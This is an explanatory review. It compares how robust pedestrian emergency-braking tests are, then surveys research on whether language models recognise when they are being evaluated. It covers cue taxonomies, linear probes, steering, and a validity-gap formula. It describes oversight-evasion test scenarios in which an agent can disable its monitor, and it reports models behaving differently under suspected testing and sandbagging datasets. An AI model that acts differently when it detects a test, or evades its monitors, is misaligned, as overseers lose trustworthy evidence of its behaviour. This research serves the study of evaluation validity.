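| Car | Day, standard | Day, high-visibility | Night, standard | Night, high-visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Honda Accord | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 2025 Toyota Camry | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
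| 2025 Chevrolet Malibu | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 2025 Tesla Model 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Total out of 20 | 18 | 19 | 12 | 13 |

The night totals of 12 and 13 are close because opposite changes in individual cars offset each other. The Malibu did better with high-visibility clothing. The Accord braked in three of its five runs with standard clothing, but it never braked or warned the driver with high-visibility clothing.

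Five runs are too few to show whether the outfit changes how a single car responds. If it made no difference to the Accord, all three of the car's responses would occur in the standard runs about one time in twelve. A change at least as large as the Malibu's would happen by chance about one time in four. But the Accord's result is more convincing because another Honda, the CR-V, did not respond to a dummy in reflective clothing in any condition of a separate experiment.

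Fluorescent fabric therefore did not solve the problem for the Accord. But in daylight, the same car braked for the same outfit in all five runs. Software that had learned to recognise only the dummy's usual clothes would probably have failed in daylight too, which makes it more likely that the problem comes from how the reflective material looks in headlights.

The Tesla's daytime results show how the test procedure can affect the score. AAA's drivers lifted off the accelerator within half a second of a warning, which in an electric car slows the wheels. In the daytime runs with the standard dummy, the Tesla never braked automatically. It missed the dummy by 14 to 22 cm in three runs and hit it at about 26 km/h in the other two. The three misses count as successes in the table, although a driver who ignored the warning might have hit the dummy.

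AAA had run the same night test in 2019 with earlier versions of these four models, which hit the dummy in all 16 runs. The newer versions avoided it in 12 of 20 runs, a large improvement, at least for a dummy in standard clothes.

### Crashes with real people

Crash records cover real pedestrians in whatever they were wearing. Kidd and Spivey cite a 2022 IIHS study by Jessica Cicchino, which found that pedestrian AEB reduced the rate of police-reported pedestrian crashes by 27% but brought no benefit at night on unlit roads. The nighttime finding agrees with AAA's 2019 tests, in which no car responded to the dummy at night, so the dummy results were in the right direction at least for the effect of darkness.

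Crash studies lag behind the cars on sale, so Cicchino's result is weak evidence about the newer systems that AAA tested in 2025. Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues still describe the benefit of driver-assistance systems for pedestrians and cyclists as limited in *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios* (2026), citing a dozen studies published up to 2025.

A track test measures how often a car avoids a dummy in one scenario, whereas the 27% crash figure covers every kind of police-reported pedestrian crash, so subtracting it from a success rate on the track would not give a validity gap. In the German and Swedish data that Petersson and colleagues analysed, just over half of pedestrian crashes involved a car going straight ahead and a pedestrian crossing its path. Most of the others happened while cars were turning or reversing, or while the pedestrian was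 walking along the road.

If a system prevents half of the straight-crossing crashes, which make up 53% of the total, and none of the others, total crashes fall by 0.5 × 53%, or about 27%. A system that handles straight crossings better could produce the same reduction if it often faces higher speeds or hidden pedestrians. Crash totals alone therefore don't show whether the problem is a poor dummy or a poor choice of scenarios.

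They also can't settle the question about reflective clothing unless the records say what the victims wore. A study of road workers would be more informative. If cars with AEB were less likely than cars without it to hit ordinary pedestrians at night, but no less likely to hit workers in reflective clothing, the study would support the track finding with data on real people.

### Varying the scenario

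Euro NCAP has begun to reward systems that cope with variation. Palao, Schram and colleagues explain in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* that systems optimised for narrow test conditions may score highly and then do worse after small, realistic changes. One test, in which a car ahead brakes, used to have four cases and now covers eleven combinations of speed and seven points of impact.

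For frontal collisions, about 80% of the marks come from a standard range of conditions and 10% from an extended range with higher speeds or smaller overlaps. The last 10% depend on "robustness layers", which are controlled changes to a standard scenario. A car can earn these marks in a scenario only if it earns at least half of the marks for that scenario's standard range.

Some layers change how the target moves, such as its speed, starting position or direction. The manufacturer predicts how the car will perform, and Euro NCAP checks the prediction by testing a randomly selected layer on the track. If the car does worse than predicted, it fails that layer for that scenario.

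Early research on four cars gave some support to the idea that small changes matter. Systems that did well in the basic scenarios usually continued to do well after moderate changes in speed or point of impact, until there was much less time to react. Adding layers to the scenarios made performance worse. Changes in the target's speed, direction or starting position often had the largest effects, but a parked car, a few traffic cones or a partly hidden pedestrian also caused large failures in some cars that had done well without them. Because Palao and colleagues report these results only qualitatively, the results support the claim that some systems are fragile but not an estimate of how many.

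Sensors may contribute to failures that look like poor decisions. In *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, Perez, Aparicio and colleagues drove one production-grade camera and one radar towards car targets. Darkness degraded the camera's performance most and hardly affected the radar. Turning the target also reduced the camera's detection rate at long range and its accuracy at closer range, although this change was meant to test decisions rather than perception.

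### What surrounds a real pedestrian

Petersson and colleagues worked on VERDAS, a Swedish project whose partners included Volvo, Toyota and two insurers. The project based its test variations on real crashes. Besides crash statistics, the researchers examined 140 straight-crossing crashes in detail, using accident photographs, reconstructions and, in some cases, images from the car's camera.

Of the 140 cases, 124 had street furniture or other clutter, and 99 had several posts on the pedestrian's side of the road. In 67, something blocked the view of the pedestrian, most often a moving, stopped or parked vehicle. The researchers did not choose these cases at random, so the proportions may not hold for all crashes. Even so, an empty track with one dummy on it differs from most of these cases.

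The dummy's movement is also simpler than a person's. Measurements at a crossing in Stockholm showed that people often speed up just before stepping into the road. At a Norwegian crossing, many took a diagonal short cut. A standard dummy moves straight across and reaches a constant speed within the first metre or so.

The project used these findings to propose new versions of existing tests, such as ones with a row of bollards or a signpost in front of the pedestrian's path. According to Vinnova's *VErification methods for Robust Driver Assist System performance (VERDAS)*, Euro NCAP included the proposals in its 2026 protocol. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) specifies posts 7, 12 and 23 cm thick, the same sizes that Petersson and colleagues give for sign, traffic-light and street-light posts at the crash sites. Other variations add parked bicycles, a second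 pedestrian or the headlights of an oncoming car. One variation moves the dummy at 8 km/h, and another starts it a quarter closer to the car's path.

Most crossing tests will still take place on an empty track. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2026) includes the dummy's speed, starting position and direction in the random checks, but not clutter. Euro NCAP relies on the manufacturer's evidence for clutter unless it specifically requests a track test. The project's successor, which runs until December 2027, is preparing proposals for the 2029 protocol. According to Vinnova's *VErification methods for Robust Driver Assist System performance 3 (VERDAS 3)*, the 2026 update still leaves out some relevant accident scenarios.

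### Three video clips or a change of clothes?

None of Euro NCAP's track variations changes the dummy's clothing. Its early research included a high-visibility jacket and a dark dress, but it adopted only some of the variations it tried, after considering whether they were practical, repeatable and relevant. Euro NCAP groups colour, accessories and shape in a layer called "appearance", for which manufacturers provide recordings from real roads as evidence.

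In its *Field Data Template* (2026), Euro NCAP asks for at least three clips, each 3 to 5 seconds long, in which the system classifies a pedestrian correctly. These clips have an advantage over a track test because they show real pedestrians, but the manufacturer chooses them. A system that recognised only one in ten pedestrians in reflective jackets would produce three good clips in about 30 encounters, and a fleet of test cars would record far more encounters than that. The manufacturer could also submit clips that show unusual coats but no reflective clothing.

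The template also asks for detection rates and the distance driven, but manufacturers may leave out figures they consider commercially sensitive. Euro NCAP says it aims to judge whether manufacturers have made reasonable efforts, not to compare their performance. Palao and colleagues accept that this makes the assessment less independent and call it a transitional arrangement.

Carmakers also have little incentive to fix a system that ignores people in reflective clothing, because the appearance layer is worth only about 1% of the marks. Ten layers apply to a typical pedestrian crossing scenario, and together they are worth about 10%.

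One reason not to test appearance on the track, according to Perez and colleagues, is that sensors are trained to recognise real people and vehicles, and might not recognise an artificial target once its appearance has changed. This is a serious objection to a dummy with a new shape, but a weaker one to a dummy in different clothes, because the clothes are real. In AAA's daytime tests, all four cars warned and braked in every run with the high-visibility outfit, so changing the clothes did not in itself stop them from recognising the dummy.

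IIHS's researchers and AAA both recommend testing with more kinds of clothing. As with car targets, a laboratory could keep the standard outfit for comparisons and draw others at random from a published list. If a system fails with two of the ten outfits on a list, drawing one outfit gives a 20% chance of finding the fault, and drawing three gives a 53% chance. A manufacturer might decide to test all ten even if the laboratory drew only one.

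Before adding an outfit to the list, testers should check that car sensors respond to the dummy wearing it as they do to several real people in the same clothes. Otherwise a car could lose marks for a fault in the dummy.

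## What tells a language model that a case is a test?

Kidd and Spivey changed a dummy's clothes, repeated the test, and found that a Mazda did not respond to reflective strips. Researchers can look for the cues a language model uses in the same way, but they have far more to vary. A test prompt can differ from a real user's in wording, layout, subject, the files it mentions, and which model wrote the earlier replies. Unlike a braking system, a language model can also combine such cues and infer that the case is a test.

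Researchers have three main ways to find out whether a model recognizes tests. They can show it a transcript and ask whether the conversation was a test, but this measures an ability that the model may use only when asked. They can let it work undisturbed and count how often it mentions a test, but this misses everything the model does not write down. Or they can record the numbers it computes internally while reading, and train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to tell tests from real use by those numbers. However, the probe may pick up a difference between the two sets of cases that has nothing to do with testing.

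### Sorting transcripts

*Do models know when they are being evaluated?*, an interim report from early 2025, compares models' judgments of whether a case is real with people's. The three researchers, from MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, first rated 198 prompts and transcripts by how real each one looked. They then showed the same cases to several models and asked, for example, whether the exchange was meant to help a real user or to test the AI. The models' ratings correlated with the researchers' at about 0.8 for agent tasks, in which the model works through many steps with tools, and at about 0.6 for chats.

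People can therefore serve as a rough first check on how real a prompt will look to a model. But the researchers compared two sets of impressions, so the correlation doesn't show that either set was right. GPT-4o's and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ratings also correlated more closely with each other, at about 0.9, than with the researchers' ratings. The models may respond to the same cues that people overlook, or the human ratings may be noisy, since the three raters often disagreed.

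The project grew into a larger study that used the true origin of each transcript. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested how well nine leading models could sort 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources into tests and real use. The models were scored by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study's best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent tasks. A model ranks about one pair in six the wrong way round at 0.83, and one in twenty at 0.95.

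Later papers give different figures for how well people did on this task. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) gives a human AUROC of about 0.92, while *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.819. The second figure may cover only the chats in the collection, because Nayan and colleagues compare it with results on chats alone.

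EvalDetectBench is a newer collection of 746 transcripts, with 413 tests from 29 benchmarks and 333 real conversations, many of them coding sessions that developers published. A model answers up to five questions about each transcript, and its score for that transcript is the share of answers that amount to "test". Some questions mention testing, while others ask about indirect signs, such as whether the person making the request already seems to know what a good answer looks like. Li and colleagues chose the questions separately for each model because the fixed set from the earlier study lowered some models' AUROC by up to 0.08.

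Across 12 models, AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model in each commercial family scored highest. From oldest to newest, OpenAI's three models scored 0.78, 0.80 and 0.83, Google's two scored 0.76 and 0.87, and Anthropic's three scored 0.76, 0.88 and 0.89. Haiku is Anthropic's smallest type of model, so age is not the only difference among its three. Four models with public weights scored between 0.78 and 0.81. The newest of the 12 came out in March 2026, and if the trend has continued, current models score higher.

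Models can disagree about whether the same transcript is a test. One task in GDPval, a benchmark of office work, asks for a profit-and-loss spreadsheet and adds that someone will grade the final message. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the grading as decisive evidence of a test. GPT-5.4 called the case practical because real work gets reviewed too.

GPT-5.4's answers also depended heavily on which question it was asked. For GDPval and a set of software-repair tasks, it classified at most 5% of transcripts as tests when asked about the motive behind the request, but more than 89% when asked where the request came from. Both answers could be reasonable, because benchmark designers often build such tasks from real work.

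### The question is a cue too

Users almost never ask a model whether their conversation is a test, so the question is a sign of one. Some models in the Needham study gave this as a reason for suspecting a test, as one of its researchers acknowledged in a comment on Ivanov's *It's hard to make scheming evals look realistic for LLMs* (2025). Li and colleagues chose AUROC partly to limit this problem. If the question raises a model's suspicion equally for every transcript, the transcripts stay in the same order from least to most suspicious, and the AUROC doesn't change. This doesn't help if the question raises suspicion more for ambiguous real conversations than for obvious tests.

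Another commenter on Ivanov's post pointed out that the question changes the odds from which the model starts. Suppose that a model flags 80% of tests and 20% of real conversations. If half of all cases are tests, 80% of the flagged cases really are tests. If only one conversation in a thousand is a test, the figure is

(0.001 × 0.8) / (0.001 × 0.8 + 0.999 × 0.2) = 0.4%

A model that is good at sorting test transcripts from real ones when asked may therefore have little reason to suspect a test unprompted, and would need a much stronger cue to do so.

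Li and colleagues treat how well a model distinguishes tests from real use when asked as an upper limit on its evaluation awareness, because a model that fails when asked is unlikely to succeed unprompted. That reasoning fails if a model recognises a test but denies it. Neither they nor earlier researchers have checked whether models answer honestly.

### Contradictions, threats and placeholder names

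Models that sort transcripts can also give their reasons. Needham and colleagues grouped these reasons into a taxonomy, and Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, use four of its categories:

- task formatting: a rigid layout, such as multiple-choice options or a sterile, formal question
- synthetic inputs: invented details, such as a mock website or oversimplified variable names
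- memorisation: the model recalls a published benchmark
- meta-reasoning: the model infers from the context that someone wants to test a particular ability

A model can memorise a benchmark well enough to identify it from a question. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was given a question about how to stab a balloon, it correctly named XSTest, a benchmark that checks whether models refuse harmless requests that sound violent. Rewording the question might not disguise its origin if the model has memorised the idea behind it.

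Singh and Chaudhary applied the taxonomy to six small models. In those with fewer than 5 billion parameters, formatting and synthetic inputs made up more than 90% of the reasons. In the largest, with around 12 billion, they made up about 60%, and memorisation and meta-reasoning about 35%. Singh and Chaudhary also calculated how much each word or symbol contributed to the verdict. In one small model, the most influential 5% accounted for about 70% of the signal, compared with about 45% in a larger related model. Removing a few telltale words should therefore work better on small models than on large ones.

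The MATS researchers used regression, rather than stated reasons, to find which features of a case predicted how real it looked to the tested models. They first had a model label each case for features such as typing errors. In chats, multiple-choice options were the strongest sign of a test, while typing errors suggested a real user. An ethical problem made both chats and agent tasks look less real. In agent tasks, simplified tools and placeholder names such as "foo/bar.py" suggested a test, and a user who changed the requirements halfway through suggested real use.

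Formal standing instructions made agent tasks look more real but chats less real. This result was probably an accident of the data, because the researchers had produced many of their "real" agent sessions themselves with one coding tool, Aider, and formal instructions happened to set those sessions apart.

Ivanov studied scenarios that test whether an agent will evade its overseers. In a typical one, the agent reads an internal memo and learns that management's goal differs from its own. It also learns that a monitoring system will shut it down if it acts against management, and that it can edit the file that controls the monitoring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet estimated the probability that it was being tested at 0.9 to 0.98 for these scenarios, and mostly at 0.1 to 0.35 for real agent prompts from Ivanov's team. The table shows how often it mentioned each reason.

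| Feature of the scenario | Mentioned |
|---|---|
| Later instructions contradict the original ones | 97% |
| Threats if the AI does not comply | 89% |
| Monitoring tools and suspicious technical details | 83% |
| Embedded emails or documents that an AI would not normally see | 74% |
| Apparent design as a test of alignment | 69% |
| Resemblance to an attempt to manipulate the AI | 54% |
| Sensitive internal messages | 49% |
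| File paths that seem planted to test for leaks | 43% |
| Artificial ethical dilemma | 37% |
| Every element that a perfect test would need | 31% |

Ivanov's explanation is that fairly short prompts with a stark conflict and outside pressure are very common in tests and rare in real life. The percentages alone only weakly support this. All the scenarios contain a conflict by design, so the 97% partly reflects how the benchmark was built. Claude may also have reached its verdict first and found reasons afterwards.

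The edits to the scenarios are better evidence. When Ivanov's team let an editing model drop the conflict, Claude no longer classified the scenario as a test. Edits that changed the style but kept the conflict lowered Claude's estimate only slightly, so the conflict influenced its verdict as well as its explanation.

A reader of the post proposed a simpler hypothesis that also fits this result, that models may treat any serious moral dilemma as a probable test. That rule would be accurate for now, because most of the dilemmas models see are tests. But a model that followed it would also classify real fraud at a real company as a test, so classifying an invented case as a test would not prove that the details were unrealistic.

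### Remarks that nobody asked for

Models sometimes bring up testing without being asked. Claude 3 Opus, when asked to find a single fact in a long text, once speculated that someone had inserted the sentence as a joke or to test its attention. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), a model playing a sceptical character complained about a "lightning round" of scenarios, and later guessed that the evaluator was checking whether its advice stayed the same. The researchers had presented all the scenarios in one long conversation, so the series of unrelated dilemmas was a cue. This character, whose instructions described it as wary of exploitation, was the most vocal about being tested, so a model's persona may affect how often it makes such remarks.

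Researchers usually count a model's remarks about being tested by having a second model search the first one's reasoning. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) ran 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark three times on each of six open models. At least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign that the model was aware of being tested, and at most 0.2% stated this awareness explicitly.

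A low count of remarks about being tested can mean that a model rarely recognises tests or that it rarely mentions them. The UK's AI Security Institute compared Claude Opus 4.5 with its successor, Opus 4.6. The rate at which the model identified tests when asked after each interaction rose from 12.5% to 45.5%, while the rate at which it mentioned a test unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Counting only unprompted remarks would have suggested that the newer model was worse at recognising tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites this case as a reason to distrust falling counts.

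### A direction inside Llama 3.3 70B

A linear probe needs neither a question nor a remark. As a language model reads, each of its layers represents every token (a word or part of one) as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers collect these lists for cases labelled as tests and cases labelled as real, and subtract one average from the other:

w = average activations for tests − average activations for real cases

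The result, w, is a direction in the space of activations. To score a new prompt, researchers multiply each token's activations by the matching numbers in w, add up the products, and average these sums over all tokens. A high score means the prompt's activations resemble those of the tests.

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built such probes for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model with 80 layers. They trained probes at every layer on six sets of data. For each set, they kept the layer with the highest AUROC on questions from the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests what models know about their own circumstances. The six AUROCs ranged from 0.642 to 0.829. These scores are somewhat inflated because Nguyen and colleagues calculated them on the same questions they used to choose the layers.

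For the rest of the study, the researchers used a probe with an AUROC of 0.816 because it worked best on other collections of prompts. They trained it on pairs of identical questions about whether the model was in a test, one answered "yes" and the other "no". A random direction scored 0.517 on the same questions, prompt length scored 0.584, and the number of special characters scored 0.598.

Nguyen and colleagues then applied the probe to four sets of prompts for studying deception. It classified 100% of the insider-trading prompts as test-like, 94% of those about sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), 81% of the role-playing prompts and 37% of a set called AI Liar. They suggest that AI Liar looked more authentic because its prompts are concise and describe realistic situations. If they are right, Llama's internal activations mark the other three sets as artificial before the model generates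 any text.

Two details make that conclusion less certain. In the insider-trading and sandbagging sets, scripted conversations in which the AI deceives someone tended to score as more test-like on the probe than honest ones. Both kinds came from the same test material, so testing can't explain the difference, and the probe may partly respond to deception. The probe also misclassified some real requests that resembled mathematics problems, such as one for the three least common values in a list. Benchmarks contain many such problems, so the probe may have detected the type of question rather than its purpose.

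### Multiple choice or a test?

Benchmarks mostly use rigid layouts that most real users don't, so a classifier that detects only the layout will appear to detect tests. The questions that Nguyen and colleagues used to score their probes have this weakness. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, separated the test questions from the real ones with an AUROC of 0.993 by counting words. Words such as "choices" and "would" indicated a test, while "write" and "me" indicated a real user. The controls for length and special characters could not have revealed these differences in wording.

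Noël's result means that a high score on those questions is weak evidence that a probe detected anything deeper than layout. It doesn't prove that the probe in Llama detected layout, because the word counter learned from the labelled questions themselves and the probe did not.

Devbunova separated the two explanations by varying format and context independently. She used four groups of prompts. The first two are the usual ones, benchmark questions in their normal layout and real requests in free form. For the third, a language model rewrote real requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The fourth consists of opening lines from a dialogue benchmark, which look like ordinary conversation. She trained one probe on the first two groups and another on all four, using activations from Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the share of each group that the probes classified as tests.

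| Prompts | Trained on the two usual groups | Trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions, benchmark layout | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Benchmark dialogue, free form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real requests, free form | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real requests, benchmark layout | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe detected layout almost perfectly but did not detect context. Tone made no difference. When Devbunova had the real requests rewritten in formal academic language but left in free form, the probe still classified almost none of them as tests. Neither probe flagged any prompts from two benchmarks of harmful requests, so a probe that easily detects standard benchmarks can miss safety tests completely.

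The second probe's success is harder to interpret. It may have learned the difference between testing and real use, as Devbunova concludes. But its evaluation used prompts from the same four sources as its training, so it could also have learned to recognise those sources. Evaluating it on prompts from a fifth source would help settle the question.

Models asked whether a transcript is a test can also mistake benchmark layout for a sign of one. Nayan and colleagues asked 37 open models to separate tests from real cases in the Needham chats, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.714. On Devbunova's crossed prompts, the best model reached only 0.622. Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 on the chats to 0.508 on the crossed prompts, which is almost chance. It correctly labeled most benchmark questions as tests, but it also labeled nearly all the real requests in benchmark layout as tests.

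A model that relies on layout can still recognise tests, because hardly any real users type four lettered options. This works as long as testers keep using that format. Free-form prompts would hide a test from a model that uses only layout, but not from one that infers the purpose of the questions.

Probe results also depend on how researchers word the training prompts. Noël wrote six ways to announce a test and six ways to suggest real use, and combined them into 36 probes with the same task text. He applied these to Qwen2.5 models of four sizes. With one pair of wordings, larger models scored higher, with a correlation of 0.94 between score and size. With another pair, which differed only in how it suggested real use, larger models scored lower, with a correlation of −0.82. A study with one pair of wordings therefore can't show that larger models represent tests more clearly, and adding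 wordings would help with this in a way that adding test questions would not.

### Who wrote the transcript?

Transcripts of real use contain replies from whichever model the user chose. Li and colleagues found that this choice affects how real the conversation looks. They took real coding sessions by six models and had each model classify about 50 sessions from each of the six. Differences between the models that produced the sessions explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, though they should have explained none because all the sessions were real. Sessions by Claude Opus 4.5 looked most real to every classifier, including competing models. Models did not simply favour their own family, since the average score was 0.498 for sessions from the same family and 0.521 for others.

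An authorship effect can look like evaluation awareness. If a model answers one yes-or-no question per transcript, its AUROC is

AUROC = (1 + h − a) / 2

where h is the share of tests that it calls tests and a is the share of real conversations that it calls tests. The sessions by Opus 4.5 scored 0.155 lower than the others. If a collection took all its real conversations from Opus 4.5 and all its tests from other models, a gap of that size would by itself produce an AUROC of about 0.58, even for a model that could not recognise tests at all.

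In EvalDetectBench, the effect seems to have gone in the opposite direction. Its real conversations come from many models, and those written by GPT and Gemini models look relatively test-like, so they are harder to tell from tests. When Li and colleagues partly corrected for authorship, the AUROCs of six leading models rose by 0.03 to 0.07. The uncorrected range of 0.76 to 0.89 may therefore understate how well those models recognise tests.

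Li and colleagues deleted up to nine messages from the end of conversations and had another model rewrite them, but this did not remove all of the author's traces. Authorship still explained between 8.4 and 11.3% of the variation, with no steady decline as they replaced more messages. The earlier messages evidently still carried the author's style or reflected the kind of work that the author's users had requested.

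To separate style from tasks, they cut each session down to the user's first message and one reply. With the original replies, average scores for the six models' sessions differed by up to 0.147. When each classifier wrote its own reply instead, the difference shrank to 0.096, so style accounted for a good part of it. The order also reversed. Opus 4.5's sessions again looked the most real with the original replies, but its users' requests looked the most test-like once those replies were replaced. Li and colleagues recommend taking real transcripts from the same model family as the model under study, which is difficult for a model that nobody has used yet.

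### A model that marks its tests

The three methods' results mostly do not agree, though they should if the methods measured the same thing. Across the 37 open models, Nayan and colleagues found no significant correlation between how well a model sorted transcripts and how clearly a probe could separate tests in its activations. Heidari and colleagues compared probe scores with unprompted remarks, prompt by prompt, and found correlations below 0.19 in every layer of every model. However, their models made so few remarks that a strong correlation was unlikely anyway.

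When methods disagree, researchers can't tell which is wrong, because they have no independent record of which prompts a model recognised as tests. Donnelly and colleagues tried to create one by training an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on 164,470 invented documents. The documents described a fictional family of models that add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe that someone is testing them. Further training removed most mentions of tests from the model's reasoning but kept the sign in its answers.

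When the system prompt identified the model as a member of this family, the model added the sign to more than 99% of its answers on two standard question-and-answer benchmarks, but did so for only 5% of harmful requests from the HarmBench safety benchmark and 0.2% of Anthropic's agentic misalignment scenarios. When the system prompt also stated that the interaction was an evaluation, the HarmBench rate rose to 94.3%. So the model associates the sign with tests, but unless told it was being evaluated, it used the sign mainly for prompts that look like exam questions.

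Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared. They used ten linear probes and two newer kinds of tool that translate activations into words, but none worked reliably.

The sign is an imperfect record, though. In the second round of training, the examples with a sign were benchmark prompts and those without one were ordinary chats, so the model could have learned to use the sign based on a prompt's layout. Before any of this training, 13.5% of the model's outputs on the agentic misalignment scenarios mentioned that it might be under evaluation, far more than the share in which the trained version used the sign. Some of the probes' apparent errors may therefore be errors in the sign.

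## Does a model behave differently when it recognises a test?

Volkswagen's software recognised the emissions test and then changed how the engine ran. A language model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour, so studies of how well models detect tests can't show on their own that test results are misleading. Researchers also need to know how much a model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test, and in which direction.

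### From suspicion to a validity gap

Let q be the share of test cases in which a model suspects a test, and r the share of real cases in which it does. Let s be the rate at which it acts harmfully when it is suspicious, and u the rate when it is not. Testers then measure a harmful rate of qs + (1 − q)u, while the rate in deployment is rs + (1 − r)u. If s and u are the same in tests and in deployment, subtracting the second rate from the first gives

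validity gap = (q − r)(s − u)

Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 60% of tests and in no real cases. It never acts harmfully when it suspects a test, and acts harmfully 5% of the time otherwise. Its rate of harmful behaviour is then 0.4 × 5%, or 2%, in testing and 5% in deployment, so testing understates the rate by 3 percentage points.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested distorts test results only if the suspicion changes its behaviour and arises at different rates in tests and real cases. Results are therefore still valid if the model recognises every test but behaves the same anyway, or if it behaves very differently when suspicious but is suspicious just as often in real cases.

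Detection scores measure only the first factor. For yes-or-no answers, an AUROC of 0.8 corresponds to the 60-point difference in the example, though models probably suspect a test less often when they aren't asked about it.

The second factor can also be positive. A model might act less carefully in a simulation because it thinks nobody can get hurt. If the model in the example acted harmfully in 10% of suspicious cases instead of none, the test would measure a harmful-action rate of 8%, making the model look more dangerous than it is.

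If testers knew in which runs the model suspected a test, they could correct the score by leaving those runs out. In the first example, this would raise the estimated rate of harmful acts from 2% to the correct 5%. But if the model is suspicious in 60% of all runs and mentions it in only 10%, leaving out that 10% raises the estimate only to 2.2%. The correction also assumes that the suspicious runs involve the same kinds of task as the rest, which may not be true.

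### Telling the model that the case is real

Telling a model whether it is being tested is the simplest way to change its suspicion. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, first as written and then with each of four added framings. They told the models in one framing that the situation was real, and in another that a grader would assess the response.

They call the resulting difference the "safety validity gap":

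safety validity gap = |S₁ − S₂|

S₁ and S₂ are the values of a safety measure, such as the share of harmful requests the model complies with, in two contexts that match in meaning but differ in how much they resemble a test. The absolute value doesn't show the direction of the effect, so the researchers also report signed differences. Both contexts are tests, so comparing them shows how much behaviour changes with the prompt, not how far a test score is from behaviour in deployment.

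The average share of requests that the models complied with depended on the framing and on who scored the answers:

| Framing | Scored by a language model | Scored by keywords |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0% | 17.9% |
| "Real situation" | 12.2% | 17.3% |
| "A grader will assess your response" | 13.2% | 17.4% |

Mentioning a grader lowered compliance by 4.8 points, and calling the situation real lowered it by 5.8 points. If suspicion made these models behave better, calling the situation real should have raised compliance instead. Both sentences may have changed something besides suspicion, by indicating that the answer matters and so making the model more careful. An unexplained assurance that a situation is real may also look like part of a test.

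Calling the situation hypothetical had the opposite effect in a few mid-sized models, where it raised compliance. The largest increase was 30.1 points, in Qwen2 7B.

The averages hide large differences between models. When a language model judged the answers, 21 of the 140 combinations of model and framing differed significantly from the plain request, and the largest drop was 44.3 points. With keyword scoring, only one of the 140 differed significantly, so researchers who used only that method could have concluded that framing has no effect. Nayan and colleagues also ran identical harmless prompts through the same procedure, and the rates differed by at most 0.83 points. This rules out noise in the procedure as the cause of the larger differences, but doesn't explain why the added sentences had an effect.

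A second experiment used one small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and 2,587 pairs of requests that differed only in whether they described the task as real or hypothetical. The model refused outright in 16.5% of real tasks and 10.7% of hypothetical ones. Compliance barely changed, from 11.2% to 11.4%, because ambiguous answers replaced the lost refusals. The model therefore looks less safe on hypothetical tasks if one counts refusals, but about the same if one counts harmful answers.

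Signs of evaluation awareness in that model's reasoning rose from 1.7% to 3.9%. This increase is too small to explain the 5.8-point fall in refusals, unless the model mostly left its suspicion out of its reasoning. A model may simply treat a hypothetical request as less serious, whether or not it thinks someone is testing it.

Among the open models, those that were best at telling test transcripts from real ones changed their behaviour least when told about a test. The correlation was −0.79, and −0.77 after the researchers allowed for model size. But the framings were blunt, and a model that does not respond to a sentence about grading could still respond to subtler cues.

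### Rewriting without changing the task

Rewriting the whole prompt is subtler than adding a sentence to it. The rewriter tries to make the prompt look more like real use while keeping the task the same. If the model's behaviour changes, the cues in the original wording probably affected the model's original behaviour.

It is hard to check that the rewrite changed only the model's suspicion that it is being tested. Nayan and colleagues rewrote questions from the Situational Awareness Dataset that ask a model whether it is under its developer's oversight. Even their mildest rewrites, neutral paraphrases, significantly reduced the accuracy of 13 of 36 models, while the accuracy of other models rose. A change of wording that looks harmless to a person can therefore affect a model's answers in ways that are hard to predict.

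A rewrite can also appear to remove the difference between test and deployment questions when it has not. Rewriting cut Gemma 2 9B's accuracy at telling the two apart from 57.5% to 33.8%, but a linear probe on the model's activations could still separate the rewritten questions with an AUROC of at least 0.98. A tester who only asked the model would have concluded that it could no longer tell them apart. The probe can't show whether the model used that information, though, so the rewrite may still have changed what mattered for its behaviour.

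### Pushing the activations

Steering leaves the prompt as it is and changes the model's internal activity. While the model reads and writes, researchers add a multiple of a probe's direction w to its activations h:

h′ = h + αw

A positive α steers the model towards the activity typical of tests, and a negative α steers it towards the activity typical of deployment. The words of the task stay the same, so any change in behaviour must come from the steering. Nayan and colleagues build on the work of Hua, Qin and colleagues, who in 2025 proposed using steering to make models act as if they were deployed even when they recognise a test.

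Nayan and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B at three layers, which changed the share of harmful HarmBench requests that succeeded by 7.5 percentage points, or 15 of 200. Steering the model towards "evaluation" made it less safe, and steering it towards "deployment" made it safer. Random directions of matched size had no such effect. This model therefore seems to misbehave more often when it suspects a test, so tests that arouse its suspicion would overstate how often it misbehaves.

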